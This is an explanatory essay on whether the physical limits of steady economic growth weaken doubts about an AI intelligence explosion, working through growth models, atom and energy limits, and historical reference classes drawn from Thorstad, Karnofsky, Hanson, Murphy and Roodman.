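# Whether the limits of steady growth answer doubts about an intelligence explosion

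## The objection, the reply, and what has to be judged

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve their own design, each improved system speeds up work on the next, and machine intelligence comes to far exceed human intelligence. Sceptics object that such growth is so far outside experience that only very strong evidence could make it believable. Some proponents reply that the growth people are used to, a few percent a year in the world economy, cannot last for thousands of years. They conclude that the long-run future will differ from the present in any case, so it isn't safe to assume steady growth by default.

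### The singularity hypothesis

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out how this process repeats, which Good left implicit: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

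In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, states this idea precisely enough to debate. Following a 2012 anthology, he requires any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will end in a discontinuity in human history. His quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, so the hypothesis claims that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it exceeds humans by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and human history changes discontinuously. One proponent, the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote of a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

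The growth also has to be sustained. In the comments under a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, one reader asks why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. The reply is that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader still disagrees, arguing that the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents, however long the growth lasts.

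Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one in *rebooting the singularity*, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad rejects this argument. In a 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he described the weak version as growth that need not accelerate or go orders of magnitude past humans. He objects to the strong version, and called the weak one an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion.

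### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The strength of the hypothesis depends on what "accelerating" means. Growth rates usually measure percentage change, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as the same growth as a rise from 2 to 4, although the second is twice as big in absolute units. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage per period is growing exponentially. It accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms, and its doubling time is constant, at about 35 years for growth of 2% a year.

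Ord sets out the standard way to write down the alternatives. Let *A* be the size of the quantity, *k* a constant, and *r* a number for how strongly present size feeds back into further growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

Growth is exponential when *r* equals 1 and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with *A*, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth needs an extra term, d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*, where *K* is a ceiling. While *A* is small compared with *K*, the extra term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As *A* nears *K*, growth slows toward zero, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

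The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 2% a year, compounded continuously. The hyperbolic one has *r* equal to 2, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7.4 | no value (infinite at year 50) | 5.1 |
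| 350 | about 1,100 | no value | almost 10 |

Early figures are a poor guide to which curve a process is on. The hyperbolic quantity grows at 2% a year at first, 10% in year 40 and 100% in year 49. The exponential and logistic columns agree to the first decimal place at year 25, but by year 350 the exponential figure is about a hundred times the logistic one.

Thorstad makes this point with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

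Nobody needs to believe in the infinity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models does. The usual view is that a hyperbola may describe a process well for a while, until some limit takes over, just as an exponential often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. The while can be short and still matter, because a hyperbola covers an enormous range of levels in its last stretch. (Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date, so "faster than exponential" and "hyperbolic" are not quite the same thing.)

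Thorstad's own figures show why ordinary exponential growth is not usually enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take 20 years. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months, about three days later.

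Bostrom gets this curve from two assumptions. The first is that the design effort going into AI grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, because the AI does the designing. The second is that the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence is inversely proportional to the level already reached. Together they make the rate of improvement proportional to the square of intelligence, which is the case *r* = 2. If the effort per unit stayed constant, the same model would produce only exponential growth. Timescales like Bostrom's are typical of the hypothesis. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Harris puts the characteristic span at years or months at the most.

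### The growth-rate objection

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt such growth. The first is that a reasonable person should start out skeptical. He considers it an extraordinary claim that growth will stay exponential or hyperbolic until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice, and he holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

A footnote in Thorstad's paper defines the slogan's terms, which are often left vague. An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, meaning the probability a person gives it before considering the evidence under discussion. Extraordinary evidence is strong enough to make such a claim significantly credible.

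The strength of the evidence needed to reach even odds depends heavily on the prior probability of the hypothesis. Thorstad attaches no number to his prior, so the figures here are made up. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis one chance in a thousand, then meets evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true. Someone who started at one chance in ten would need evidence only nine times more likely.

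Thorstad thinks low confidence in an intelligence explosion is appropriate until there are many excellent reasons to expect one. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He says it would not be enough to show that very fast growth is possible, that present evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few suggestive considerations favour it.

Thorstad's other four reasons are that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that finite resources and physical laws slow rapid growth, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing capacities underlying it. A proponent has to answer those with evidence about research and computers. The growth-rate objection depends instead on a comparison, because Thorstad calls the growth rates unusual, and a rate can only be unusual compared with some baseline.

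The most obvious background is the economic record, and Holden Karnofsky states the sceptic's case from it better than many sceptics do. His 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* discusses how much proof such forecasts need. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was defending the view that AI might automate scientific research this century. He suggests that people who react with "that's too wild" usually have a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may say that a new company will be the next Google, but almost none of the perhaps millions of start-ups become anything like Google.

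The economic version of the objection is that the world does not change as fast as AI of the kind Karnofsky describes would require. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries, and such AI would imply much faster growth, possibly 100% a year or more. If that change were coming, growth should already be picking up, but it was stagnating in the most developed economies when he wrote. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective and says it makes him especially doubtful of forecasts that put such AI at 2036 or earlier.

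### The reply

His main answer is to look further back in economic history. The best-known version of this answer is Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*, an essay from the same year that compares two pictures of that history.

One chart shows the world economy since around 1950 on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant percentage growth rate. The economy's path is close to straight, and a dotted line extends it into the future. Karnofsky calls the view that this trend will continue "Business As Usual". People who hold it expect steady change that is noticeable over ten years and large over forty, but never too fast to keep up with.

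The other chart begins in 5000 BC. Its line is almost flat for most of its length, then bends upward and is almost vertical near the end. Several dotted lines branch off from it in different directions. Both charts use the same historical data, but the first covers only a sliver at the right-hand edge of the second. The second chart shows that growth of a few percent a year, which looks normal in the first, began only a couple of centuries ago and is the fastest that has ever lasted.

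Karnofsky also argues that steady growth cannot last much longer on that scale. At 2% a year, in about 8,200 years there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He names three futures that could follow. In stagnation, growth falls to near zero, suddenly or over centuries. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year or even every week, and slows only when it reaches the limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe permanently sets civilisation back or ends it.

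Set out as an argument against the growth-rate objection, the reply has five steps:

1. Growth at a constant percentage rate multiplies without end, while the resources it draws on are finite, so steady growth meets limits.
2. Growth at today's rate must therefore end.
3. So the future holds stagnation, explosion or collapse.
4. None of these is more extraordinary than the continuation of present growth, which cannot continue indefinitely.
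5. So a person who predicts an explosion carries no special burden of proof.

Karnofsky wrote before Thorstad's article came out, so he was not answering it, and he does not go as far as step 5. He wants people to take stagnation, explosion and collapse seriously, but he also allows for a future that is none of the three. In his essay on the burden of proof, he grants that part of the burden remains. The five steps are the strongest argument a proponent could build from his material.

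A sceptic will find it hard to dispute the start of the argument, because Thorstad's own case includes physical limits that halt rapid growth, and he refuses to project any present growth rate indefinitely. The dispute is mostly over step 4. Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" when it has a low prior probability. A proponent who calls endless steady growth extraordinary may mean the same, or may mean only that it would be astonishing if it happened. Step 4 answers the objection only if it compares probabilities over the period in which the explosion is supposed to take place.

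### Six questions for a judge

Steps 1 and 2 depend on quantities, including how long growth at today's rate could last. A limit two centuries away would matter to a forecast for this century, but a limit eight thousand years away might not.

Anyone who bases a prior probability on the past has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases or span of history to treat as normal. Karnofsky's two charts suggest different reference classes.

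The record alone may not settle that choice, so the next step is to look at economists' models of why growth stays steady, speeds up or fades. The sceptic's baseline is stronger if ordinary forces keep an economy growing steadily, and weaker than it looks if steady growth needs very special conditions.

If growth at today's rate is certain to end within ten thousand years, how likely does that make a break before 2100? And how much of that probability should go to an explosion rather than to stagnation or collapse?

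This reasoning about economies may not carry over to machines. Karnofsky's charts show gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Thorstad's objection concerns the general intelligence of artificial agents, which has no agreed unit of measurement and no record going back to 5000 BC.

A judge needs those answers before taking up step 5 and deciding who bears the burden of proof and how heavy it is.

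## Calculating how long present growth could last

Working out how long growth could last takes two numbers, a growth rate and a limit. If the economy grows by a fraction *g* each year and can reach at most *F* times its present size, it hits the limit after *t* years, where

*t* = log *F* / log(1 + *g*)

The base-ten logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086, so an economy growing 2% a year grows tenfold about every 116 years (1 divided by 0.0086). The hard part is choosing *F*. Two well-known calculations base it on the number of atoms in the galaxy, and a third uses the energy output of the Sun and other stars.

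### Running out of atoms

The economist Robin Hanson (2009) made the earliest of the three in *Limits to growth*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He starts with a world economy that doubles about every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year, and projects that growth over 10,000 years.

1. 10,000 years divided by 15 is about 667 doublings.
2. 2<sup>667</sup> is about 10<sup>200</sup>, so the economy becomes 10<sup>200</sup> times as large.
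3. The solar system has about 10<sup>57</sup> atoms and the galaxy about 10<sup>70</sup>. The galaxy holds most of the mass within a million light-years.
4. 10<sup>200</sup> divided by 10<sup>70</sup> leaves 10<sup>130</sup> economies of today's size for each atom.
5. Today's economy supports roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people. Each atom would therefore have to support 10<sup>140</sup> people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10<sup>140</sup> times better.

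Growth at Hanson's rate would become hard to sustain long before year 10,000. In about 3,000 years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10<sup>60</sup>. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that every atom in the galaxy would then have to support one person at today's standard of living.

Karnofsky based his calculation on Hanson's but made it more cautious. He uses 2% a year, his guess at frontier growth, which is growth in the richest economies, where it cannot speed up by copying richer ones. (The American economy grew by about 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020, and by about 2% a year from 2015 to 2020.) The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is about 0.0086, so 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year gives 8,200 × 0.0086 = 70.5 factors of ten, making the economy about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size.

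To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky takes the highest estimate he found of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> times the mass of the Sun. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kg, so the galaxy's is 9 × 10<sup>42</sup> kg. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10<sup>−27</sup> kg, gives 5.4 × 10<sup>69</sup> atoms. This overstates the count because hydrogen is the lightest element, and Karnofsky rounds it up further to 10<sup>70</sup>. Even so, each atom would have to sustain three economies the size of today's.

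### Running out of energy

In 2011, the physicist Thomas Murphy, of the University of California, San Diego, did a similar calculation for energy on his blog, Do the Math. Energy use in the United States has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy uses a lower rate, 2.3%, because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. He starts from a world total of 12 terawatts (12 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts).

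Solar panels with 20% efficiency on every square metre of land would supply about 7,000 terawatts, about 600 times the starting level. Energy use would reach that in 275 years. Perfect panels covering the oceans as well would extend this to about 400 years. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, or 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> times the starting level. That is 13.5 factors of ten, so energy use would match the Sun's entire output in 1,350 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, which adds eleven more factors of ten and 1,100 more years. Murphy rounds the total to 2,500 years. He treats the average star as being as bright as the Sun. If it were a tenth as bright, energy use would match the galaxy's output about a century sooner.

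Fusion or some unknown technology would not change the Sun figure, since any source at all would have to outshine the Sun within about 1,400 years. Heat would be a problem much earlier. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. In a 2022 comment for the journal Nature Physics, Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, works out the resulting surface temperature. In slightly simplified notation:

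*T* = [(*S* + *p*) / 4σ]<sup>1/4</sup> + 33

*T* is the temperature in kelvin. *S* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun, and *p* is civilisation's waste heat in the same units. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which relates temperature to radiated power. The final 33 degrees is the warming from greenhouse gases, which Murphy holds fixed.

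Water boils at 373 K. Subtracting the 33 degrees leaves 340 K, and the Earth radiates at that temperature when *S* + *p* is about 3,030 watts per square metre. Waste heat would have to supply about 2,070 of those watts. In 2000 it supplied about 0.11, so it would have to grow about 19,000-fold. That is just under 4.3 factors of ten, which would take a little over 400 years at one factor of ten per century.

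The heat limit applies only to non-solar energy that people use on the Earth's surface, because sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. A civilisation could avoid this limit by moving its industry into space, where the Sun's output would be the next limit.

Murphy's dates are upper limits on how long the growth could last, not forecasts. He calls the assumptions of his original post deeply flawed. He expects energy use to level off much sooner, because population growth is slowing and fossil fuels will run down. He also notes that growth in energy use has weakened over the past 50 years.

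### Why the growth rate matters more than the limit

The table applies the formula to several growth rates and to limits of very different sizes. Each limit equals the size of today's economy multiplied by the number of atoms available.

| Growth per year | Solar system (10<sup>57</sup> atoms) | Galaxy (10<sup>70</sup>) | Observable universe (about 10<sup>80</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,200 years | 16,200 years | 18,500 years |
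| 2% | 6,600 years | 8,100 years | 9,300 years |
| 4.7% (Hanson) | 2,800 years | 3,500 years | 4,000 years |
| 30% | 500 years | 610 years | 700 years |
| 100% | 190 years | 230 years | 270 years |

Doubling a low growth rate cuts the time roughly in half. The observable universe has 10<sup>23</sup> times as many atoms as the solar system, but basing the limit on it lengthens the time by only 40%, because the time depends on the logarithm of the limit. At 2% a year, a limit a million times higher adds about 700 years.

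So errors in the astronomy hardly matter. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the galaxy's mass at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> solar masses and count only 6.5% of that as ordinary matter. That gives about 10<sup>68</sup> atoms, about a forty-sixth of Karnofsky's figure, which makes his date about 190 years earlier. Extra energy also changes the date little. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that turning all the galaxy's ordinary matter that isn't already in stars into new stars would keep Murphy's growth going for about another 50 years.

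The faster an economy grows, the sooner it reaches its limit, and Karnofsky uses this to show how brief an explosion would have to be. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing for at most about 250 years, since 250 doublings is a factor of 1.8 × 10<sup>75</sup>, more than 10,000 times the number of atoms in the galaxy. Doubling every month could last at most about 20 years. Computing power, which has grown much faster than the economy, has a similar limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that if it kept doubling every two years, it would reach the theoretical maximum for a one-kilogram computer in about 250 years.

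At 0.1% a year, the economy would need about 160,000 years to grow by a factor of 10<sup>70</sup>. So if one economy per atom is anywhere near the right limit, the economy can't keep growing at today's rate for tens of thousands of years, but it could keep growing slowly for that long.

### What expansion into space can add

Karnofsky's 10<sup>70</sup> atoms are more than anyone could reach in 8,200 years. Nobody can travel more than 8,200 light-years in that time, and the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. Murphy's date for using up the galaxy's starlight is also too early for anyone to have reached all of its stars.

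Suppose people spread from the Earth in every direction at the speed of light, *c*. After *t* years they reach a sphere with a volume of (4/3)π(*ct*)<sup>3</sup>. The volume grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/*t*, which is 2% a year after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000 the volume grows a thousandfold, while an economy growing at 2% a year becomes about 10<sup>77</sup> times as large.

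Matter comes in clumps, so the supply would arrive unevenly, and no real expansion would go at the speed of light. But on average, the amount of matter within reach can't grow faster for long than a sphere expanding at that speed. Once the sphere's growth rate falls below 2%, an economy that keeps growing at 2% has to get more and more value out of each atom.

Sandberg and Manheim test how far that could go under very generous assumptions. They suppose that the whole mass of the Milky Way is turned into people, about 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> of them, and that each produces 10<sup>100</sup> dollars of value a year. Reaching that output in 100,000 years would require average growth of only about 0.3% a year. Growth of 2% a year over the same period would multiply the size of the economy by 10<sup>860</sup>. They conclude that in the very long run the economy can grow at most like a power of time,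 which is slower than any exponential.

### Whether value needs matter

Even that conclusion puts a limit on how much value a person can produce. Economists measure output by what people will pay for it, not by how much material it uses. An email can use far less material than the letter it replaces and be worth more to the recipient.

Hanson made his atom calculation in reply to this objection. He had said that growth would slow because people would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and because the speed of light limits how many more atoms they can get. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009) that he found this baffling. Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century, and asked why growth of 1% or 10% a year couldn't then go on forever inside simulations. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. If people accept virtual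 goods in place of real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having what they want.

After Hanson answered with his 10<sup>140</sup> figure, Caplan imagined in his next Econlib post (2009) a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine, inside which whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why that person's standard of living shouldn't count as infinitely higher than ours.

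In a response added to his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson shows how such numbers would affect someone's choices. He imagines a person at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their standard of living. They can have today's average standard, 20 times subsistence, for certain. Or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice and get a standard 10<sup>140</sup> times subsistence if every die comes up 1, but stay at subsistence otherwise. The certain option is worth √20, or about 4.5. The gamble offers a 10<sup>−69</sup> chance of a prize worth 10<sup>70</sup>, which is worth 10 on average, so they should roll the dice. Hanson couldn't see how virtual reality could offer creatures like us anything that good.

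The dice example makes Caplan's "infinitely" hard to accept. A machine that grants every wish might satisfy someone completely, but that satisfaction could still be finite, perhaps only a few times better than a good life now. But Hanson's reply also relies on a view of what people can value, since no law of physics limits how much someone can want something. Caplan soon conceded to Hanson, in another Econlib (2009) post, that repeated doublings of the population must eventually lower income per person, at least for flesh-and-blood lives rather than vivid simulations. He added that "it has to stop sometime" was just as true when there were 10,000 humans, and that "sometime" still seems a long way off.

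### Counting the possible arrangements

Another way to look for a limit is to count the possible arrangements of matter. Many physicists think that a region of space with a given amount of energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If so, one of those states is the most valuable, and growth cannot continue past it.

Toby Ord questioned this in a 2009 comment under Hanson's post. He noted that the finite number of states is a conjecture, though probably a true one, and that some arrangement of matter might have infinite value. His most useful point was that a finite list of values has a largest member, but this doesn't establish how large it is or how fast it rises as the region grows. Another reader of Overcoming Bias agreed that physics limits the number of states without limiting their value, but added that someone inside the region has to experience the value. That person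 is made of matter too, so the number of ways to value things is also finite, though very large.

Sandberg and Manheim's figures show that the same physical limit allows very different durations of growth, depending on how value relates to information. They estimate that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years can store at most 10<sup>134</sup> bits. If value rises in proportion to the number of bits, even an economy that started with a single bit would use them all after about 15,600 years of 2% growth. If value can instead rise as high as the largest number those bits can record, which has about 3 × 10<sup>133</sup> digits, 2% growth could continue for about 10<sup>135</sup> years. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that any sensible idea of value consists of storing enormous numbers. That seems right, but it is a judgment about value rather than a conclusion from physics.

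Research on where new ideas come from has given the optimists a better argument. Paul Romer (1993) and Martin Weitzman (1998) suggested that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. Jones (2022) writes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that the combinations from a child's chemistry set outnumber the atoms in the universe. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible combinations, so 233 ingredients give more than 10<sup>70</sup> of them. On this view, people might keep finding better uses for the same atoms for a very long time.

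However, even a very large number of recipes may not include an enormously valuable one. Suppose the usefulness of recipes follows an exponential distribution, so that very good ones quickly become rare. The best of *N* recipes is then about ln *N* times as good as the average, and the best of 10<sup>70</sup> is only about 160 times as good. If very good recipes are less rare, as in the Pareto distribution that economists often use for incomes and city sizes, the best one could be vastly better. The number of recipes is therefore not enough to calculate how long growth can last, because that depends on how value is distributed among them.

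Someone also has to test the recipes. Weitzman argues in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. Jones likewise treats the possible combinations as practically endless and our capacity to process them as the constraint. If each tester took one recipe, testing 10<sup>70</sup> of them would require as many testers as there are atoms in the galaxy.

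### Karnofsky's perfect year

Many readers of Karnofsky's essay made the same objection as Caplan. Karnofsky answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He grants that people could in principle have several world economies per atom. It would be enough for one person to have an experience that the market valued at 10<sup>85</sup> dollars, around 10<sup>71</sup> times what the world now produces in a year. He then tries to show how strange that would be.

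He asks readers to imagine that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world economy produces in a year. In a "perfect year", every second is that good. He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year, and asks how long 2% growth would take to reach that total value.

He takes a year to be about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds long, but 365 days of 86,400 seconds make about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup>. With the correct number, the value of the whole galaxy is about 3 × 10<sup>77</sup> times today's world economy, a tenth of his figure, and 2% growth would reach it in about 9,000 years instead of 9,150. The mistake makes almost no difference because growing tenfold takes only 116 years at that rate.

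After another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one. Karnofsky wants a positive reason to expect such growth, and he doesn't think a trend only a couple of centuries old provides one. He says he never meant the calculation as a proof that such growth is impossible. He also doubts that a civilisation able to create that much value would get there by growing steadily at 2% a year. He thinks it would be more likely to discover how to arrange matter for the most value and then come close to the limit quickly.

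This argument works well against anyone who expects future people to enjoy human pleasures in human bodies. It is weaker against someone who only expects the official growth figures to continue. Statisticians calculate real growth by comparing each year with the next and multiplying the results together. After thousands of years the total may be 10<sup>77</sup>, even though nobody choosing directly would value one future year as much as 10<sup>77</sup> present ones. Karnofsky avoids this problem by stipulating that he means 2% more each year of whatever is really valuable about today's output. If the statistics can diverge from that value, measured growth might continue after growth in anything worth having has stopped.

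### When an energy limit becomes a limit on GDP

Murphy's energy limits arrive much sooner than the atom limits, so it matters a lot whether they would also stop economic growth. They limit the rate of energy use, but GDP also depends on how much output people get from each unit of energy. GDP grows at approximately the growth rate of energy use plus the rate at which energy per unit of output falls. Murphy's figures for the world are about 2% and 1% a year, which gives GDP growth of about 3% a year.

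If energy use stopped growing, the economy could still grow, but only as fast as the energy needed per unit of output fell. Murphy argues that this decline must also end. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. If lighting kept improving at its historical pace, it would reach that maximum before the end of this century.

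Murphy argues that services that use little energy, such as counselling or trading art, could not keep the economy growing indefinitely once physical resources stop growing. Suppose that half the economy depends on physical resources when those resources stop growing, but the total economy keeps growing tenfold each century. That half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, and one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he argues that energy would instead settle at some fixed share of GDP, perhaps 5%, and that the other 95% would then have to stop growing too.

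That last step doesn't follow. Energy can keep a fixed share of spending while its quantity stays the same, if its price rises as fast as total spending. In a standard economic model, output is *A* × *E*<sup>0.05</sup>, where *E* is energy and *A* stands for technology and all other inputs. With competitive prices, energy always takes 5% of spending. If *E* is constant and *A* rises by 2% a year, output also rises by 2% a year, and energy never becomes free. Expected Optimism, a blog that covers the dispute, reports that Hanson made a similar point against Murphy by showing mathematically that an economy can grow with one input fixed as long as another keeps growing. Hanson still expects growth to end, because he expects diminishing returns to everything.

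The model shows that output can grow while energy use stays fixed, but not that *A* can keep rising. With fixed energy use, 2% growth for 1,000 years would require about 400 million times as much value from each unit of energy, and 8,200 years of it would require Karnofsky's factor of 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>. Physics limits the energy, matter and information storage within reach, but it sets no maximum on what a joule or an atom can be worth to someone. The claim that GDP growth must end therefore also depends on judging that this worth can't rise without limit at close to 2% a year. That judgment is safe over 10,000 years, because even a trillionfold error in the limit would change the date when growth must end by only about 1,400 years. It's much less secure over the next few centuries, when output per unit of energy would only have to keep rising by amounts that people can imagine, and no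 calculation here puts a limit on GDP within this century.

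## Choosing the stretch of history that counts as normal

Physical limits allow a wide range of growth rates this century, so forecasters rely on the past and have to decide how much of it to use. Anyone who calls either an explosion or endless steady growth extraordinary is comparing it with some reference class, and different reference classes give very different forecasts for 2100.

Even today's growth rate depends on the measure. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. In January 2026, the World Bank forecast 2.6% for 2026. The Fund adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries. World population is growing by a little under 1% a year, so all three forecasts imply growth of roughly 2% per person.

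### Steady growth in the richest economies

Sceptics usually start from frontier growth, using the United States to represent the frontier. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Tom Davidson discusses this trend in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether the world economy could be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts the American series in 1820 and gets 1.7% a year.

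If 2% growth continues, Americans in 2100 will be about 4.3 times as rich as they are now. The best argument for this baseline is that electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during the 150 years it covers, and none of them moved the long-run growth rate very far. The data are also better than for any earlier period.

Experts seem to expect steady growth to continue. In a survey Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that world output per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the organisers had, in effect, chosen recent history as the reference class before anyone answered. They showed respondents growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but gave no figures for earlier centuries and mentioned nothing that might speed growth up.

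Growth is also not steady when measured by total output, which is the measure used to define explosive growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so growth in total output has slowed considerably while output per person has kept growing at the same pace. The steady record also covers only 150 years, which Davidson thinks is too little evidence to rule out a future increase in growth, given that growth has increased before.

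### Hanson's growth modes

Over a longer span, growth has sped up. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) uses estimates of world output going back two million years to model history as a few periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. The simplest version is a sum of several exponential curves. All of them are there from the beginning, but a fast-growing curve that starts out tiny makes no visible difference until it overtakes the slower ones.

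Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reports the doubling times Hanson found. The last row of the table applies the two earlier speed-ups to the industrial doubling time.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | about 140 times |
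| Possible next mode | 9 to 16 days | | 140 to 250 times |

Hanson thought such a change could come within a century. He extrapolated from only two transitions, which are too few to establish how large or frequent such transitions usually are.

Hanson's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is also odd, because the world economy has never doubled that fast. Bostrom explains that in Hanson's model the present economy still mixes farming and industry, so it has yet to reach the full industrial growth rate of 11.6% a year. But growth hasn't moved toward that rate since Hanson wrote. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If industry's doubling time is 19 years, the same method gives a next mode that doubles every one to five months, rather than every week or two.

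Adding population growth to growth per person in Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gives total growth of 0.4% a year in 1750, 1.3% in 1825, 2.2% in 1905 and 3.4% in 1995. The 1750 figure is very rough and relies on two countries. If it is right, the growth rate about tripled in the next 75 years, the fastest acceleration in the series. Explosive growth by 2100 would require the rate to rise tenfold in about the same time.

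### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, then also at Open Philanthropy, tried to describe the whole acceleration with one equation. In simplified form:

growth rate of *Y* = *sY*<sup>*B*</sup> + δ + random shocks

*Y* is gross world product. The constant *s* reflects how much output people reinvest and how effective that reinvestment is, and δ covers steady losses such as decay. *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. It equals *r* − 1 in Ord's equation, so apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic if *B* is above 0.

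Roodman lets chance enter at every moment and affect everything that follows, whereas a simpler method would draw a smooth curve through the data and treat each departure from it as an error with no later effects. An epidemic that shrinks the economy, for example, leaves people with less to reinvest, which can delay growth for a very long time. One set of parameters can therefore produce many histories, including some in which nobody ever invents the wheel.

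Roodman fits the model by calculating the probability of each observed level of output from the one before it, then choosing the parameters that make the whole series most likely. His preferred version uses 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and the oldest count about a third as much as the newest. He estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by roughly 46%. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 10<sup>−69</sup>.

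That tiny number rests on the assumption that the equation is right and will stay right, which Roodman doesn't believe. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that must eventually matter. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, a similar acceleration ends with output crashing to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that this instability could lead to much faster growth or to disaster.

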